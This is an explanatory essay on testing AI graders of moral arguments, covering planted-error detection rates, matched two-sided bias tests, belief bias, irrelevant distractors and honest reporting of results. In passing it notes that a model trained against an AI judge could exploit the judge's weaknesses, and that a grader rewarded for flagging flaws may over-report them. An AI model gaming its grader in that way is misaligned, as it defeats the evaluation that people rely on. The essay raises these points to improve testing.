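Suppose a careful study of 40 models finds a strong link between catching planted errors and judging moral arguments well. If a developer then trains one of them on thousands of planted errors and raises its detection rate from 70 to 92 per cent, the study doesn't show that the model's moral judgment has improved. Schoolchildren who know more words tend to read better, partly because they have read more. But drilling a child on the 200 words in a vocabulary test will raise the child's score without doing much for their reading. Similarly, models in the study may catch more errors because they are larger or learned from better data, which also improves their judgment. Training on planted errors raises the detection rate without changing the model's size or the data it first learned from.

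In the study by Song and colleagues, some students got a little of this kind of practice by answering seven multiple-choice questions, mostly about recognising common reasoning errors, before writing their critiques. On a letter about banning advertisements aimed at children, those who answered the questions without feedback averaged 2.0 points out of 4, compared with 1.4 for students who went straight to writing. On a letter about paying students for good grades, the questions made no significant difference. Song and colleagues point out that the advertising letter contained several of the errors the questions covered. The other letter's main error was mistaking a correlation for a cause, and students had to think of other explanations themselves.

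If practice at recognising errors doesn't reliably help students write about errors, it is unlikely to improve their judgment of moral premises. Many students also liked the idea of cash for grades and tended to endorse the letter instead of criticising it. Song and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability*. Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments from one's own side of an issue. If it doesn't decline with ability, clever graders may be as prone to it as anyone else.

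Training on planted errors could even make a grader's judgment worse. A model rewarded for every planted flaw it reports may start to report more flaws in general and treat contested premises as mistakes. A grader that learned to check only logic and facts would instead let weak moral premises pass.

To find out, the developer can measure how well the grader agrees with experts about premises and weights before and after training, using arguments that weren't in the training. The developer should also give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on an unrelated task, such as spotting spelling mistakes, to see how much the scores change anyway. The developer should repeat the check if the grader is later used to train another model. The researchers who trained Qwen to judge critiques expect that a model trained by such a judge could find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

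## What error checks free of ethical theory are good for, and how to report them

A detection rate can't replace a test of moral judgment, but it has advantages over one. Most of them exist because it is a theory-independent check, meaning that someone can apply it to an argument without first choosing an ethical theory.

### What the checks are worth

Suppose a hospital's ethics committee includes a priest, a utilitarian and a lawyer. They can quickly agree that version B is invalid and that a grader who praised its logic made a mistake, even though they may never agree on a mark for version D, which treats confidentiality as an absolute rule. If the committee rejects the grader for such mistakes, no member can complain that the others imposed their morals.

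Researchers already screen human graders this way. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics. The survey included two pairs in which one argument was a deliberately damaged version of a good one. Of 310 participants, 292 chose correctly both times, and the researchers dropped the rest. The screen removed people who may not have been reading, but it didn't show that those who passed were good judges of arguments. A hospital could use such a check to reject a grader that fails it before paying ethicists for further tests.

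The checks are also cheap to repeat. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 language models on 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. It ran every model under 12 combinations of instructions and settings, at a total cost of about $500. A developer could afford to run a test like that on every new version of a grader. Expert marks on contested premises can also be reused, but once the arguments leak into training data, the experts have to mark new ones. One reason Dycke and Gurevych generate their flawed papers automatically is so that they can always test on new ones, though with moral arguments someone still has to read each altered copy.

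A correct report of a flaw also gives the author something definite to fix. An argument with an invalid step or a false premise doesn't support its conclusion as it stands, but the conclusion may still be true. Poddar and colleagues give this example: all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. Versions A and B also share a conclusion, and B's failure doesn't count against it. So a grader should tell B's author that the argument doesn't show that the doctor must stay silent, but shouldn't tell them that the doctor may speak. If an essay offers three separate arguments and one fails, the other two are unaffected.

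### Planting the same flaw on both sides

Seeded flaws can reveal a moral bias even though the flaws themselves are morally neutral. The tester writes arguments in pairs, one on each side of a moral question, and plants the same flaw in both. Version B argues that the doctor may not tell the daughter. Its partner could be:

- A doctor must keep a confidence if breaking it is likely to cause serious harm. Telling the daughter is not likely to cause serious harm. So the doctor may tell her.

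Both arguments treat "if" as though it meant "only if". Suppose a grader reads 20 such pairs, with these results:

| Arguments | Flaws caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| For telling the daughter | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Against telling her | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Both sides together | 30 of 40 | 75% |

Reporting only the pooled rate of 75 per cent would leave out the 40-point gap between the two sides. If this grader marked essays, it would miss 45 per cent of such errors by trainees who argued for silence, but only 5 per cent of those by trainees who argued for telling her.

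The gap is unlikely to be luck. The flaws come in pairs, so the tester can look at the pairs in which the grader caught only one flaw. With these totals, there are either eight such pairs, all favouring silence, or ten, nine of them favouring silence. A fair grader would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, only about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 13 to 61 points if the two sides are treated as separate samples.

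The tester should also compare false alarms on the two sides. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 6 of the 20 clean arguments for telling her and only 1 of the 20 against. Its d′ is then about 2.2 on one side and 1.8 on the other, so it separates flawed from clean arguments almost equally well on both. The difference is mainly that it holds arguments for telling her to a stricter standard, which is still unfair to the trainees who make them.

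The flaws may instead be harder to see on one side because of sentence structure. Poddar and colleagues made copies of their syllogisms with invented words, such as "All blargs are zimons". A tester could do the same with the confidentiality arguments. If the grader catches the flaw equally often in the two nonsense versions but at different rates in the real ones, the subject matter is probably affecting its judgment.

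### Belief bias in people

People judge logic unevenly too. When the plausibility of a conclusion affects how people judge the reasoning, psychologists call it belief bias. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* distinguishes this from myside bias, which comes from a person's own stance. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people judged invalid syllogisms to be valid about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*.

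Vladimíra Čavojová and colleagues used something close to the two-sided design to test reasoning about abortion. Jarrett (2018), in *"My-side bias" makes it difficult for us to see the logic*, reports that they asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly students, about their views and then gave them 36 syllogisms. Some conclusions favoured the pro-life side, some favoured the pro-choice side, and some were neutral. Participants had to assume that the premises were true and say only whether the conclusion followed.

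Participants had trouble accepting valid arguments against their own view and rejecting invalid arguments that supported it. The effect was modest but statistically significant. It was larger among people with experience or training in logic, and the researchers weren't sure why. So a hospital shouldn't assume that a human grader who has taken a logic course will treat both sides alike.

Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, used everyday fallacies instead of syllogisms. They wrote 50 bad arguments about five issues, including euthanasia, with the same five types of fallacy on each side of each issue. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate how well justified each argument was, from 1 to 5. Fallacies that supported the reader's own view averaged 2.63, and those that opposed it averaged 1.98.

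On a given side of an issue, attitudes explained 21 per cent of the variation in ratings on average, and thinking skills and scientific literacy explained a further 7.4 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours attitudes, because Marin and colleagues entered them into the analysis first, which credited them with any variation that skills and literacy could also explain. But when they averaged each person's ratings over all 50 fallacies, skills and literacy alone explained about 21 per cent. Much of the bias cancels out when ratings are averaged over both sides, so the average looks more like a measure of skill. A detection rate pooled over both sides hides bias in the same way.

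Their results are more reassuring than Čavojová's in one respect. People with better reasoning skills were better at spotting fallacies in arguments for their own side, so skill reduced the bias instead of increasing it.

The two-sided design won't catch every kind of unfairness. In *Myside bias in thinking about abortion* (1995), students graded notes that imaginary students had made for a class discussion. Most gave higher grades to one-sided notes than to notes that covered both sides, even when the one-sided notes opposed their own view. A grader with that preference could treat pro-life and pro-choice essays identically and still penalise anyone who discussed both positions. To check for this, a tester would have to include balanced arguments.

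### The same bias in language models

Poddar and colleagues measured belief bias in their 14 models by comparing two groups of syllogisms. Logic and believability agreed in the first group, as when a valid argument had a believable conclusion, and conflicted in the second. Twelve models did better on the first group, and the average gap was 10.8 points. The gap was under 2 points for the best models and 46.9 points for the worst.

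The larger gaps may not be belief bias at all. The researchers classed nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which put 122 of the 160 syllogisms in that category. By their totals, a model that called every argument invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 syllogisms in the first group but only 20 of the 78 in the second, a gap of 52 percentage points even though it ignores what the conclusions say. A two-sided test with equal numbers of flawed and clean arguments on each side avoids this problem, because a grader that rejects everything will score the same on both sides.

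How a tester words the question can also create a bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 23 model configurations and found that every one favoured a particular answer word, position or verdict. Some of these results could be due to chance, since each configuration was tested for several biases. Newer models weren't reliably less biased. Claude Opus 5 with its thinking switched off was sensitive to the answer word, its position and its label. So a tester who asks "Does this argument contain a flaw?" should also ask "Is this argument free of flaws?" and vary the order of the answers.

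A grader may also treat two sides differently because it doubts the facts in one side's example. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of even-handedness about international conflicts, uneven treatment was closely associated with models rejecting the premises of a scenario on one side only. Telling the models to accept the premises reduced the unevenness in three of them. For a logic check, the tester should therefore tell the grader to take the premises as true, as Čavojová's participants were told to do.

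### Details that should make no difference

Another way to find bias without choosing an ethical theory is to add a detail that everyone agrees is irrelevant and see whether the mark changes. Suppose we add a sentence to the start of version A saying that the doctor had a pleasant picnic at the weekend. Absolutists and utilitarians will agree that the picnic has no bearing on what she may tell the daughter, so the argument's mark shouldn't change.

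Andrew Shaw and colleagues tested models' moral choices this way in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. One unpleasant text described a foul smell. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty. Then they put each text before a moral scenario and measured how likely the model was to choose the action that followed a common moral rule.

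In one model, Llama-3.2-3B, unpleasant texts lowered that probability by more than 30 per cent on average compared with no added text, even in clear-cut cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. People usually quote this figure, but much of the drop came from adding any text at all, since pleasant and neutral texts lowered the probability too. Compared with neutral text, the largest average drop in any model was a little over 10 per cent.

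Llama-3.2-3B is also a very small model. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant change in several comparisons. Letting models reason before they answered reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Shaw and colleagues tested choices and verdicts about behaviour, not marks for arguments, so a tester would need to repeat the check on the grader.

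A single word can have a similar effect. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to short descriptions, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Positive emotions generally raised a model's rating and negative ones lowered it. They also used sets of near-identical claims. In one example, a woman is said to be justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. In up to 20 per cent of cases, adding an emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were much less sensitive than the small models, and human raters showed no systematic shift.

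Grammar can also affect a model's moral judgments. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that changing a sentence from singular to plural significantly shifted judgments of fairness in every model.

A shift is evidence of a fault only if the detail is irrelevant. Saim and Jiang found that remorse raised ratings, but some people would say remorse reflects well on someone. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) added context about consequences, emotions or relationships, and most models became more likely to choose an action that broke a rule, typically by 5 to 15 points. Better consequences may be a good reason to break a rule, so some of that change could be sound judgment.

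The tester should therefore get people with opposed moral views to confirm that a detail is irrelevant, and compare its effect with that of neutral text of the same length. The test still needs some relevant changes, such as the daughter's pregnancy, because otherwise a grader that ignored all the facts would pass.

### What the checks can cost

A good result can make people trust a grader more than they should. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show how this could happen in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, to argue about dilemmas from classic novels, and used its own judgments of which arguments were best as the reward. The model seemed to be a respectable judge. When it gave a stable verdict on a pair of human-written arguments, it agreed with human raters 78.5 per cent of the time, and 93.3 per cent where the raters' preference was strongest.

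The table shows how the training affected the model's results on other tests. The second row shows how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Matches a fable to its moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Someone who checked only whether the order of the options mattered would have concluded that the model's moral judgment had improved. The greater consistency didn't even carry over to grading. When the trained model compared other people's arguments, swapping their order changed its verdict in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once for each version of the method, so a larger model might respond differently. But their result is a good reason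 not to treat passing a neutral check as a sign of moral judgment.

Error checks can also reward safe, empty arguments. Suppose each substantive claim in an essay has a 5 per cent chance of containing an uncontroversial flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is then about 10 per cent for an essay with two claims and 46 per cent for an essay with 12. If the grader deducts marks for flaws and gives none for ideas, students will learn to make fewer claims, and a model in training will learn this faster. A teacher can reduce this pressure by using the check for feedback and letting authors correct their mistakes before grading.

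### Checks that are less neutral than they look

Some checks seem purely logical but take a side in moral philosophy. For example, a grader might report a flaw whenever an argument cites no general principle. Someone who thinks moral reasoning consists of applying rules would approve, but Jonathan Dancy, who defends ethics without principles, wouldn't accept that a good argument needs a general principle. Zhu and Lazar avoid taking sides by counting the ability to weigh considerations "with principles or without principles" as part of moral reasoning.

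One of the fallacies Marin and colleagues used, the appeal to nature, has a similar problem. Their example is the argument that the world shouldn't have more nuclear power because splitting atomic nuclei by force is unnatural. The argument is weak, but someone who believes nature deserves respect for its own sake may see an unstated premise rather than a mistake.

The logic in a formal logic program is neutral, but translating a dilemma into it can bring in a moral assumption. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used such a program to check that their dilemmas were real conflicts, in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. In the doctor's case, the duties would be to keep the father's secret and to tell his daughter. The check required the researchers to write every duty as an absolute requirement. They acknowledge that this leaves no way to say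 that one duty outweighs the other, though W. D. Ross holds that one does in such cases.

None of this affects the switch from "only if" to "if" or the false claim about the daughter's risk. But a panel whose members hold opposing moral views should check the list of supposedly uncontroversial flaws, just as it would check absurd premises.

### A testing procedure

1. Write down the decision that the test is for, and the result that would rule a grader out.
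2. Write pairs of arguments for and against, on several moral questions. Ask people with opposed moral views to confirm that every planted flaw is a flaw and that the clean versions have none.
3. Make a clean copy, a flawed copy and a harmlessly reworded copy of each argument. Add an irrelevant detail to some further copies.
4. Mix the copies and ask the grader for a verdict, a reason and a mark. Vary the wording of the question and the order of the answers.
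5. Calculate detection and false-alarm rates for each side and each type of flaw before pooling anything.
6. Reject the graders that fail. Then ask experts to mark a sample of arguments without uncontroversial flaws, and compare their marks with those of the remaining graders.
7. Repeat the test with new flaws whenever the model or its instructions change.

An editor who wants help finding mistakes can stop before the expert marks, but a hospital that wants to grade essays needs them. The table lists claims someone might make about a grader and the evidence each one needs.

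| Claim | Evidence it needs | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Catches planted errors | Detection and false-alarm rates with margins of error, plus sample flaws | A percentage with no clean versions for comparison |
| Catches natural errors | Detection rate on errors that experts have found in real moral arguments | Success with planted errors |
| Lowers the grade for errors | Lower marks for flawed copies than for clean and harmlessly reworded ones | Comments that name the flaws |
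| Treats both sides alike | Similar detection rates, false-alarm rates and marks on matched arguments, across several issues | A high pooled detection rate |
| Agrees with varied experts on premises and weights | Separate, blind marks from experts with different moral views, and their agreement with each other | Agreement with one expert |
| Recognises insight | Higher marks for an original point than for a commonplace in its place, where experts confirm that the point matters | Praise for arguments that sound thoughtful |

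Experts' agreement with each other shows how much agreement anyone could expect from a grader. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 open models and found that their rankings of arguments correlated with human rankings at no more than 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation. Experts may not agree much more with each other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared a larger Gemma model with the three experts who had rated the debate texts collected by Wachsmuth and colleagues. The model's correlations with the experts were 0.45 to 0.47, and the experts' correlations with each other were 0.43 to 0.55. Both studies concern argument quality in general, so experts who mark only moral premises may agree less.

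### Two reports of the same result

Suppose a developer's grader catches 46 of 50 planted flaws. An announcement might read:

> Our grader scored 92 per cent on a test of moral argument. It reliably tells good moral reasoning from bad, favours no ethical theory, and is ready to mark ethics essays.

The test asked only about errors, so it is no evidence for the claim about good moral reasoning. The claim that the grader favours no ethical theory confuses the grader with the test. The planted flaws were neutral between theories, but the grader may still prefer one when it judges premises. A corrected report could read:

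> The grader reported 46 of 50 planted flaws (92 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 81 to 97) and raised false alarms on 5 of 50 clean copies (10 per cent, interval 4 to 21). It caught all 20 false facts and 26 of 30 invalid inferences. The flaws were in short arguments about medical confidentiality, and a panel with opposed moral views agreed that all of them were flaws. Examples are attached. The grader caught 24 of 25 flaws in arguments for disclosure and 22 of 25 in arguments against it. The difference may be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a gap of 25 points. The test did not cover errors in real essays, the marks the grader gives, or its judgment of premises, weights and insight. The results support using the grader to point out possible errors for a teacher to check, but not to mark essays.

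The teacher's check is essential, because about half of the grader's reports would be false alarms if only one essay in ten were flawed.
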